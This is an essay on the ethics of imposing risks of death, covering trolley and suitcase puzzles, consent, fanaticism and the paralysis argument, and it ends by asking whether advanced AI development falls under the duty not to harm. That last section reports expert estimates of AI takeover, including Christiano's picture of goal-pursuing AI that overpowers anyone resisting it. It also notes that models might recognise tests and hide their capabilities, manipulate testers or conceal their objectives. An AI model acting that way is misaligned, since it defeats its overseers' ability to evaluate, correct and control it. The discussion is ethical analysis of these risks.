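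But suppose the suitcase is heavy and takes an hour to push, and halfway through the agent will see who is inside. Before she starts, pushing is in everyone's interest. Once she sees the person, pushing is no longer in his interest, so she has to stop. The half-finished push leaves him mildly traumatised and helps nobody. At the start, she would therefore have reason to find a way to force herself to continue, even though she believes that continuing will be wrong.

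She could avoid this by thinking ahead and never starting. But in another case, thinking ahead makes things worse. The agent can push at noon, while the suitcases are closed, or at one o'clock, after everyone has looked out. If she pushes at noon, the two survivors have to listen to an extra hour of screaming. She knows she won't be willing to push at one, so she pushes at noon, although waiting would have been better for the survivors and no worse for the victim.

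She could instead make a plan at noon and stick to it. But then she may push someone she can see and recognise because of what she didn't know an hour earlier. It is unclear how far back this reasoning goes. If she foresaw in 1990 that she would face an ordinary footbridge case in 2020, it would matter whether she had also foreseen who would be on the bridge. And there was probably some earlier time when a plan to push in such cases was in everyone's interest, so sticking to plans could remove the constraint altogether.

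Ignorance also comes in degrees. Caspar Hare imagines an agent noticing an ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase. The agent might then learn the person's height or childhood name, and it is hard to see which of these facts would make pushing wrong. If seeing the person's face would make it wrong, the agent has a reason to look away.

Refusing to push the closed suitcase avoids these problems, but Kowalczyk finds others. Suppose a second track runs beside the first, and on the second track the suitcase on the bridge will fall and stop the trolley. Moving someone to the same position on the second track cuts her risk of death to one in three, since she will die only if she is on the bridge. A timer controls who moves, and the agent can stop it at any of four times.

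| When she stops the timer | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00, nobody moves and the survivor is mildly traumatised | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 12:30, everyone moves | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 13:00, A and B move | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 13:30, only A moves | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Never, nobody moves | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Stopping at 13:30 is better for A than never stopping, and it isn't worse for anyone. Stopping at 13:00 is better still for B, and stopping at 12:30 is better again for C. But stopping at 12:30 is equivalent to pushing the suitcase, so an agent who refuses to push must prefer stopping at 12:00 to stopping at 12:30. Stopping at 12:00 is worse than never stopping, because it traumatises the survivor without benefiting anyone, so each option is worse than some other option.

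These difficulties are serious, but uncertainty may not be their source. Kowalczyk constructs a similar circle in which everyone can see who is where. The people change places every hour, and the agent can leave at once, wait, or push whoever is on the bridge. She prefers any option that is better for one person and worse for none, and she prefers leaving to pushing. These two preferences are enough to make every option worse than some other option. The suitcase example therefore counts against combining constraints with people's interests in general, as well as against the *ex ante* approach to risk.

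Part of the duty not to kill would not depend on whether the suitcases were closed, because pushing is certain to kill somebody either way. But if the constraint is strong enough to forbid an ordinary push, it also forbids this one, and the agent must refuse to do what all three people would ask of her.

### What consent can do

Suppose the three people could shout from their suitcases and all agreed to the push. Their agreement would be a better reason to stick to the plan than their interests alone, and it would not apply to 1990, when nobody had agreed to anything. Even so, the person on the bridge might change his mind once he saw where he was, and it is doubtful that anyone may hold him to an agreement to die.

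Consent works well when a few people can each refuse. A patient who accepts the known risks of an operation cannot complain that her surgeon exposed her to them, whereas the sleeper's complaint is partly that nobody asked him. But consent works badly when everyone bears the risk because, as *Risk Ethics* points out, a rule of actual consent would give every member of society a veto. The result would be a "society of stalemates", in which one neighbour could stop a factory that everyone else needed.

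Maheshwari and Nyholm mention that in 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and threw rocks at them, partly because they feared that the trials made their streets unsafe. A right to veto any risk imposed without their permission would have let any one resident end the trials, but also ban human drivers, who put residents at risk without permission too.

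One alternative is to ask what people *would* accept in an ideal situation. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. *Risk Ethics* doubts that this makes risks any easier to judge, because people could still disagree about how cautious to be. The Stanford entry gives an example in which a government can either reduce air pollution, which would add six months to the average life, or prevent fatal traffic accidents, which would add three months. Pollution affects everyone in much the same way, whereas a traffic accident takes many years from a few people, so a very cautious person might prefer to prevent the accidents. Lara Buchak argues that the government should evaluate the effects on each person by that person's own attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks someone who decides for another person may reasonably be more cautious than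 that person would be. Both views give weight to people's attitudes to risk as well as to the average result, though neither gives anyone a veto.

### What would favour each answer

If the roulette player owes the sleeper an apology the next morning, and perhaps some compensation, it seems that the player has already wronged him. A defender of shares could reply that the player owes the apology for his attitude, as he would if he had only planned to play. That reply would be more convincing if someone who planned to play but changed his mind owed just as much.

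The strongest evidence that imposing a risk has a share of the wrongness of the harm itself is that endangering someone is worse when the possible harm is worse. Playing Russian roulette on someone with a paintball gun is much less serious than doing it with a revolver, because being hit by paint is much less bad than being killed. If endangering people were wrong only because it dominated them or showed contempt for them, it would be harder to explain why the difference is so large. This doesn't rule out a separate duty not to impose risks, but it suggests that such a duty gets most of its strength from the duty not to harm.

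A mixed view could count a risk of death as a fraction of the wrong of killing and add a further wrong for treating someone's life carelessly. It would have to explain why a careful driver commits no further wrong against the thousands of pedestrians she passes. Hansson's principle offers an explanation, since they all benefit from a fair system that lets her drive. Whether they do is partly an empirical question. If the people living beside the busiest roads suffered the most accidents and owned the fewest cars, it would be much harder to argue that the system benefited them.

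## Small chances of killing everyone

In most of the examples so far, an act endangers one person or one group. A drive to the pharmacy might kill a pedestrian, and Joe's missile would destroy only one of the ten cities. Other acts might kill all eight billion people. Some theories treat such an act as billions of times worse than an act with the same chance of killing one pedestrian, and others treat the two alike.

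### One shared risk or eight billion separate ones

Suppose an experiment has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise harm nobody. This is a correlated risk, one that harms either everyone exposed to it or no one. Suppose also that everyone eats a food additive that gives each person an independent 0.05% chance of a fatal reaction.

| | Experiment | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 0.05% | 0.05% |
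| Expected deaths | 4 million | 4 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | 99.95% | Practically zero |
| Actual deaths | None or 8 billion | Almost certainly within 10,000 of 4 million |

A threshold of 0.1% on each person's chance of being killed allows both the additive and the experiment if the benefits are large enough. A threshold of 0.1% on the chance of killing at least one person forbids the additive and allows the experiment. Neither kind of threshold, at any level, can forbid the experiment and allow the additive.

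Yet many people would think the experiment worse. The additive would leave more than 99.9% of people alive, while the experiment could kill everyone and so prevent all later generations from existing. A constraint against killing doesn't easily explain this difference, because preventing people from existing is not killing them. A deontologist who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves has to count the lost future among the ordinary consequences.

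A threshold on probability also ignores how many people would die. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine someone about to press a button for a modest benefit. The chance that it will kill one person is just below the threshold, so she may disregard it. She then learns that the button would kill a million people, with the same probability. Surely she has to reconsider. A defender could lower the threshold as the number of victims rises. But if the threshold falls in inverse proportion to that number, it is a limit on expected killings, which is how filtered maximization works.

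### One project at four levels of risk

The theories disagree enormously about a project that might kill everyone. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The project kills all eight billion people or none of them, and refraining has no chance of killing anyone.
- If the project goes well, it saves people who would otherwise die. Only people alive now count, so it can save at most eight billion.
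- Where a theory sets no special weight or ceiling, every death counts as −1.
- The figures ignore the fact that the project saves nobody if it goes wrong. Including this would raise the required numbers by a ninth at most and would not make any forbidden risk acceptable.

Each number is roughly how many people the project must save to be permissible. "Never" means that saving everyone would not be enough.

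| View | One in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing consequences alone | 8,000 | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| Forbidding only certain or known killing | 8,000 | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| Threshold of one half | 8,000 | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| Threshold of 0.1%, total or person by person | 8,000 | Never | Never | Never |
| Forbidding every risk | Never | Never | Never | Never |
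| Two-level ranking | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Two-level ranking that ignores odds below 1 to 99 | Any benefit will do | Any benefit will do | Never | Never |
| Filtered maximization, with the figures for Gary's cars | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Killing weighs 1,000 times letting die | 8 million | Never | Never | Never |
| Weight of 1 + 999*p*, rising with the risk *p* | 8,000 | 16 million | 880 million | Never |
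| Benefits capped at 100, each killing −1,000 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Benefits capped at 100, all the killings together −1,000 | 1 | 2 | 12 | Never |

Three of the less demanding rules give the same answers as consequentialism, because none of these risks is high enough to trigger them. The two-level ranking with a cut-off is even more permissive. Under it, the agent ignores a 0.1% risk completely, so she could take that chance of killing everyone to cure a headache. Lee-Stronach would lower the cut-off when so much is at stake, but a cut-off that varies with the stakes has the problems Barrington found in the nuclear car case.

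The table omits views on which probability alone doesn't determine the answer. The strict knowledge rule requires the agent to know that the project won't kill anyone. On Smith's view, the agent must ask how much explanation the disaster would need if it happened. Hansson would ask whether the project belongs to a fair system of risks that benefits every person it endangers.

### Where the limits come from

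The limit for the moderate, who counts a killing as 1,000 deaths, takes two steps to derive. A probability *p* of killing eight billion people counts as *p* × 8 billion × 1,000 deaths, or 8 trillion × *p*. The project can save at most eight billion people, so its benefits can outweigh the risk only if

*p* < 8 billion / 8 trillion = 0.1%

When the people a project could save are the same people it puts at risk, the size of the population cancels out, and the limit on the risk is one divided by the weight of a killing. This limit would be the same for a village as for the whole world. The limit is much lower for a project that saves fewer people. If it saves a million, the risk must be below about one in eight million.

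This result depends heavily on counting only present lives. If future lives count in full, a constraint that looks almost absolute when a thousand lives are at stake would have practically no force. MacAskill and Mogensen cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies a future worth at least 10 quadrillion lives. The moderate counts killing everyone alive as 8 trillion deaths, or 0.08% of that number. She could therefore kill nearly everyone alive to raise the survivors' chance of such a future by a tenth of a percentage point.

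An absolutist with a ceiling on benefits avoids that conclusion, since no future, however large, can be worth more than 100. But she has to decide whether killings add up. If each killing counts as −1,000, killing everyone counts as −8 trillion, and the highest tolerable risk is

100 / 8 trillion = 1.25 in 100 billion

If killing everyone counts as a single violation, the limit is 10%, as it was for killing one person.

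Neither answer is believable. A limit of 1.25 in 100 billion is 800 times lower than the pedestrian's risk in the pharmacy example, and it is hard to imagine anyone showing that a large experiment was that safe. The other answer allows a 1% chance of killing everyone for the sake of twelve people. It also makes killing eight billion people no worse than killing one.

She could compromise by letting the badness of killings add up, but only to a second ceiling. To tolerate a risk of killing everyone only when it is below one in a million, she would have to value killing everyone at −100 million, as bad as 100,000 separate killings. But past some point, further killings would hardly matter to her.

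### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If killings add up without limit, a very small chance of a vast disaster can outweigh a much more certain wrong. Suppose an engineer has started a machine and learns that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. She can stop it only by killing an innocent colleague. Leaving it on means eight expected killings and stopping it means one, so if she should minimise expected killings, she should kill him.

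Philosophers call the general thesis fanaticism. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) explains it as the view that, however bad an outcome is, some tiny chance of a far greater catastrophe is worse. With only eight billion possible victims, the effect has a limit, and the engineer need not kill her colleague if the machine's risk is below one in eight billion. If an act could have any number of victims, one can always come up with a story far-fetched enough to include more.

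The decision would also depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. Whether the engineer ought to kill someone would depend on whether the probability is one in a billion or one in ten billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty notes that when an outcome is large enough, a slight change in its probability greatly changes the expected value.

There is nevertheless a good argument for taking such risks seriously. The entry makes it about benefits, but it also works for harms. Suppose an agent must choose between killing one person, picked at random from everyone alive, and taking a one-in-four-billion chance of killing everyone. The random killing gives each person a one-in-eight-billion risk of death, and the gamble gives each person twice that risk. Everyone would therefore prefer the random killing, although it is certain to kill somebody. A deontologist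 can reply that people's prospects don't settle whether the agent may kill, as in the case of the suitcases, but she then has to explain why the agent may choose the option that is more dangerous for everyone.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard it is to avoid fanaticism, which they call recklessness. In their example, a woman on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by a tenth of a percent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for a number of years with 50,001 digits, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

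A theory of such choices has three options:

- It can be *reckless* and approve of the whole series.
- It can be *timid* and reject some trade, however much the prize grows and however slightly the probability falls.
- It can deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

The puzzle also arises for harms. Suppose a sequence of prospects begins with the certain death of one person, and each step multiplies the number of victims by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a percent. Each prospect seems worse than the one before. If so, a practically nonexistent chance of an unimaginable number of deaths is worse than one certain death.

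### What ignoring tiny probabilities costs

The most obvious way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas improve on a simple cut-off with what they call tail discounting. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100,000. If an act has a smaller chance than that of turning out at least as badly as a given outcome, the agent ignores that outcome except to break ties. She treats unusually good outcomes in the same way. Because she adds up all the ways things could go that badly, she can't ignore a large risk by dividing it into many small ones, as Doris could with her missile.

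But the method gives terrible advice near the cut-off. Suppose one act has a 0.0009% chance of killing everyone and another has a 0.0011% chance of killing one person. The agent ignores the first risk and counts the second, so she prefers to risk killing everyone. Beckstead and Thomas regard this kind of result as untenable, and think timidity is especially implausible when the outcomes are bad. Even with the cut-off, a 0.0011% chance of a sufficiently large disaster can still outweigh any ordinary harm, which is hardly less fanatical than letting a 0.0009% chance do so.

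Small risks also add up over time. If each day people ignored a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance that they would have killed everyone would reach 50% after about 190 years.

The agent could instead put a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that her choices would depend on events she can't influence. If the value of good lives has an upper limit, for example, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might be trivial because life went wonderfully in distant galaxies long ago. Similarly, if the badness of death has a limit and enough people have died elsewhere, killing everyone on Earth would make things only slightly worse.

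A deontologist has an answer to this. Her constraint concerns the people *she* kills, so deaths in other galaxies don't bring her any closer to its limit. But her own past killings would, so someone who had already killed a great many people would have less reason than anyone else to avoid killing more.

Recklessness also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some very plausible assumptions, a reckless theory must rank some gambles above each of their possible results. Such a theory also makes any chance of an infinite gain better than any guaranteed finite gain, and the equivalent theory about harms makes any chance of an infinite harm worse than any finite harm. Absolutists who rejected infinite values because those values made every medication equally bad would therefore face a similar problem.

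Ignoring a recognised risk of killing everyone seems harder to defend than giving it a great deal of weight. The fear of fanaticism is a good reason to distrust arguments that rest on a chance of one in 10²¹, but not to dismiss a chance of one in a thousand, or even one in a million, when there is real evidence for it.

### The paralysis argument

Deontologists face difficulties with ordinary actions as well as unusual projects. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if remote effects count, constraints against harming forbid almost everything people do.

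They begin with a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other people on the road. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born and goes on to affect traffic, marriages and births. Some of the new people will cause fatal accidents, and others will replace people who would have caused them. Over the centuries, a single drive may lead to thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

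A consequentialist can let a chance of saving one person offset a chance of killing another, but a deontologist apparently can't. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. Anyone who shakes the box receives $1. A low roll saves a life, and a high roll kills somebody. Most deontologists would therefore refuse to shake it. Driving to the supermarket seems to be the same gamble on a much larger scale, with groceries as the reward.

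Suppose the drive would cause a thousand deaths and prevent a thousand others. If killing weighs 1,000 times as much as letting die, the drive scores −1,000,000 for the deaths and +1,000 for the people saved, a total of −999,000. If the driver stays at home, she allows a thousand people to die and a thousand to live, for a total of zero. No shopping trip could be valuable enough to make up the difference.

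The deontologist might try to restore the balance by giving extra weight to *actively* saving people. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which an agent can use a single vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Obviously she should let the five be saved, so saving people oneself can't matter a thousand times more than letting others save them.

It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with *sallekhana*, a Jain ideal of death in which a person sits motionless until she starves, to avoid harming any living thing. They think the conclusion is absurd and that deontologists must therefore give up part of their view.

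### Replies to the paralysis argument

The driver can foresee that her trip will probably lead to deaths, even though she can't tell whose, so she can't deny responsibility by saying the effects were unforeseeable. She also can't dismiss each possible death as too improbable, because the button case shows that how much a small probability matters depends on how many people might die.

Other replies deny that the driver really *does* the harm, for instance because it reaches its victims through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though he chooses how to use them and would otherwise buy them elsewhere. The driver can also do harm through a long and obscure chain of causes. If pressing a button on a box starts millions of unknown mechanisms that end up killing a man, whoever presses it has killed him.

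The essay *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism* offers a subtler version. A driver unwittingly cuts off a robber on his way to a bank, which delays the robbery by a few minutes and changes how it unfolds. She has changed which robbery takes place, but she hasn't harmed the bank's customers. Perhaps changing who is born is similar. This is convincing when the same people would have suffered much the same harm anyway, but less so when the trip eventually leads to the death of someone who would otherwise have lived to old age.

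The same essay questions whether the asymmetry between harming and benefiting is strong enough to support the argument. Having a child sets off an equally unpredictable series of harms and benefits, yet most deontologists think it permissible. The benefits of ordinary acts might greatly outnumber the harms, but if each harm weighs a thousand times as much as an equal benefit, they would have to do so by more than a thousand to one, which seems unlikely for deaths caused and prevented in traffic.

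*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints should cover only harm that people intend or use as a means. The driver doesn't intend any of the distant deaths, so she may go shopping. But a rescuer hurrying to save five people could then run over someone on a narrow road, since that death would be a side effect. The constraint also would not apply to a project that killed everyone by accident, however likely the accident was, so the only case against the project would come from weighing its harms against its benefits.

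A more promising reply appeals to each person's prospects. Unruh (2023) argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that if behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The driver's trip is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill them, so she has no evidence that it makes that person worse off. The reason against killing therefore has no extra weight, and the distant deaths and rescues cancel out.

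MacAskill and Mogensen object to an earlier version of this idea with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that cannot stop for a pedestrian when stopping would cause more than one person on board to die. Everyone has the same chance as anyone else of being the pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would still be wrong. If they are right, an act can wrong somebody without worsening her prospects. But the ambulance resembles the policy of random organ removal, because in both cases the town plans to sacrifice one person for several others. Someone driving to the supermarket has no such plan, so a deontologist could accept Unruh's view for unpredictable effects and still reject the ambulance.

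This reply has an advantage over the others because it distinguishes driving to the supermarket from running the experiment. There is no evidence that the drive worsens anyone's prospects, whereas the experiment gives everyone an identifiable 0.05% risk of death. A deontologist can therefore permit the drive without ignoring the experiment's risk of killing everyone.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. If someone devotes her life to improving the very long-term future, for example by preventing human extinction, the expected benefits might be large enough to justify the unforeseeable harms. They accept that this is extremely demanding, because everything she does would have to serve later generations. The essay on altruistic longtermism argues that even this would not be enough. Anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more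 likely, and if harms weigh much more than benefits, the chance of causing suffering on that scale could outweigh the chance of a good future.

### When refraining is dangerous too

In the cases so far, refraining from the project carries no risk. Suppose instead that a comet will kill everyone unless somebody deflects it, and that the attempt has a 0.2% chance of killing everyone first. Trying to deflect the comet raises each person's chance of survival from zero to 99.8%.

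Many of the theories forbid the attempt. A theory with a risk threshold of 0.1% forbids it because the risk is 0.2%. The two-level ranking and filtered maximization forbid it because they count the agent's possible killings against her but treat the deaths from the comet only as ordinary consequences. Even the moderate must refuse, because a 0.2% chance of eight billion killings counts as 16 billion deaths, and the comet will cause only eight billion.

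This casts doubt on the moderate's 0.1% limit. A project can save all eight billion people only if all of them would otherwise die, so the limit comes from the kind of case in which it seems absurd. The moderate wrongly counts the whole 0.2% as a risk that the agent imposes on people, when she reduces their risk of dying from 100% to 0.2%. On Unruh's view, the extra weight against killing disappears, and the attempt is clearly justified.

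Deontologists who reject the ambulance and the suitcase push can still accept the deflection. In those two cases, the agent saves some people by killing someone else. The deflection's risk is correlated across people, so if it fails, nobody survives at anyone else's expense.

The answer is less clear when people don't share the benefits equally. Suppose the comet won't arrive for sixty years. An eighty-year-old will almost certainly die before then, so deflecting it now gives her a 0.2% risk of death and nothing in return. If a billion people are in her position, the moderate counts the risk to them as two billion deaths. The moderate may still deflect the comet to save the other seven billion, but not if the risk is above about 0.7%. If half the world's population had nothing to gain, the limit would be back at 0.1%. Waiting until closer to the comet's arrival would be fairer to the old,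 though it might make the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

It can also matter who created the danger. Suppose the threat comes from a machine the agent started, rather than a comet, and switching it off also carries a small risk. If she leaves it running and it kills everyone, she has killed them. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a similar case from Jonathan Bennett, in which an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman, who will suffocate unless he moves. If he stays still, he does not merely let her die. Both of the machine owner's options therefore risk breaking the constraint, and even under the two-level ranking she should choose the safer one. The same ranking would forbid her to take an equal risk to stop a comet, although everyone alive would want her to take it.

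Real dangers are rarely as certain as this comet. If the comet instead has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and the deflection has a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, the attempt still improves everyone's prospects. If the chance of a collision is only 0.1%, the attempt doubles everyone's risk, and the constraint applies to the added 0.1%. The agent has to estimate the danger of refraining as carefully as the danger of acting, because overestimating the comet's risk could make an attempt that endangers everyone seem to protect them.

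## Whether AI development falls under the duty not to harm

The development of advanced AI may be a real example of a project that could kill everyone, and some of the companies involved say so. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If this work could kill people who never agreed to the risk, it seems to fall under the constraint against killing, as an experiment that endangered a city would. Whether the constraint forbids the work depends largely on the size of the risk. Several theories permit a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone but forbid a 1% risk, no matter how many people the project would save.

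### What the people involved expect

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Two months later he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking for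 himself and not for the board.

Other insiders had given large figures before him. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. (Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its makers intend.) Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Most of the other estimates below come from two Axios articles from the same week, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) describes the conference where Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave his estimate.

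| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year | AI takeover |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% within a decade | AI kills all humans |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much lower than the chance of a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", not further defined |

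None of these people measured anything. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at about 2%, makes fun of his own figure. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, says he took the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which everyone else he knows might. (The square root of 0.5 × 0.001 is about 0.022.)

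Christiano cites the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and he thinks the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft of their methods. These are good reasons to expect very capable systems soon, but they are less direct evidence about what such systems would do, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

The estimates also cover different events. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. A constraint against killing covers only the deaths. A deontologist who also thinks it wrong to subject people to a power they can't resist or remove has a further reason to object, and she would count the whole 10%.

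The figures are guesses, but that is no reason to conclude that the risk is small. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the pessimists are right about a 10% risk, and that otherwise there is no risk. Her own estimate should then be 1%. To lower it to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure that they are wrong, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that. Aaronson drew a similar lesson from his failure to foresee recent progress in AI: people must not "use radical ignorance as an excuse" for assuming that little will change.

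Even someone with that much confidence could object to what the companies are doing. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but his *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* condemns companies for racing to build something that their own staff think might kill everyone. This makes sense on a belief-relative "ought". A man who points a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one chamber in ten is loaded, acts terribly even if a friend has secretly unloaded it. Newport also thinks that powerful agents could do a great deal of harm without being superintelligent.

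### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the leading AI companies' conduct is morally impermissible. He starts with an example in which a taxi is carrying a passenger and his two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sensible passenger would say no.

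Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a model called GPT-5. Both are considering an act with a good purpose and a chance of disaster. Häggström notes three differences, and he thinks that each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver:

- The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model.
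- GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are also far more than four.
- The driver asks his passengers for permission. Altman has asked few of the people he might endanger, or perhaps none.

The comparison of stakes is less one-sided than Häggström suggests. AI puts two billion times as many people at risk as the taxi ride does, but it may also benefit billions. For each person, the relevant comparison is between his own risk and his own benefit. Each taxi passenger would face a 1% risk of death to save five minutes. If advanced AI gave everyone ten more years of healthy life, each person would get far more for the same risk. The taxi case shows that a trivial benefit can't justify a 1% risk of death, but people who defend AI development don't think its benefits are trivial.

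An unknown probability isn't automatically a reason for restraint either, since the true risk might be below 1%. It becomes one if the person who wants to take the risk has to show that it is small. Häggström puts this burden of proof on developers, who he argues should demonstrate convincingly, before they release a model, that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A constraint supports this demand better than expected utility theory, under which everyone should use the best available estimate and nobody gets the benefit of the doubt. If people have a claim not to be killed, anyone who wants to endanger them owes them a justification, and they don't have to prove first that they are in danger.

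Häggström thinks the developers can't meet this burden with the safety tests they run before a release. No finite number of tests can cover every situation in which a model will be used. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, so the testers have to trust the system they are testing. Testing also exposes staff to the model, which is dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports his argument. Nolan reports that the company told investors its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result.

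This demand allows some risk. Häggström would not object to a release with a one-in-10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, a release would kill 8,000 people in expectation. He gives this figure great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He doesn't say exactly what risk would be acceptable, only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

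He also finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946, three of them still called further work on the question "highly desirable". The first test had gone ahead in July 1945. OpenAI similarly concluded in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but that the risks needed further research. It released GPT-4 anyway. Nothing terrible followed in either case, but that doesn't settle whether the people in charge acted permissibly, just as an empty chamber doesn't vindicate a man who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep.

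Häggström accepts that a rule requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over every large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections where AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He points out that even a safe transition to advanced AI would transform work and society, so AI companies would need a mandate for those changes as well as for the risk of failure.

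This demand is reasonable, and democratic approval would make the decision fairer, but it wouldn't be equivalent to each person's consent. A majority that votes for a dangerous project can give up its own complaints, but not those of the minority, let alone those of people in other countries who had no vote. If the constraint against killing protects individuals even when killing them would benefit many others, a deontologist should be wary of letting a majority waive it.

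### Two per cent at a time

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023, says he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this probability his "Faust parameter". Häggström takes it as a limit for AI development as a whole, meaning that Aaronson would not think the danger a good enough reason to stop if the chance of extinction were below 2%. Part of Aaronson's case is that humanity already faces nuclear war, climate change and other dangers, and AI might help it survive them.

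In the same post, Aaronson separately estimated a 2% chance that the race to build AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing with extreme caution. He has since become less confident, writing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he ought to update his views because two of the best-known pessimists had seen further ahead than he had.

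A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. A person may be free to accept a 2% risk of their own death to learn the answers to great questions. But Aaronson's willingness to take that risk does not permit anyone to impose it on people who would rather stay alive without knowing the answers.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* releases leads to a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

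| Releases at 2% each | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

After 35 releases, catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, the developers would have to keep each release's risk below about 0.06%.

This is the accumulation problem, and a person-by-person threshold does not solve it here, because every release endangers the same eight billion people. Developers also cannot easily plan to stop before the risks add up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus emphasises continuous releases to stay competitive. If there is a limit on the total risk, somebody has to divide it among the companies. If one company's releases used all of it, every other company would have to stop, including any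 that had been more careful.

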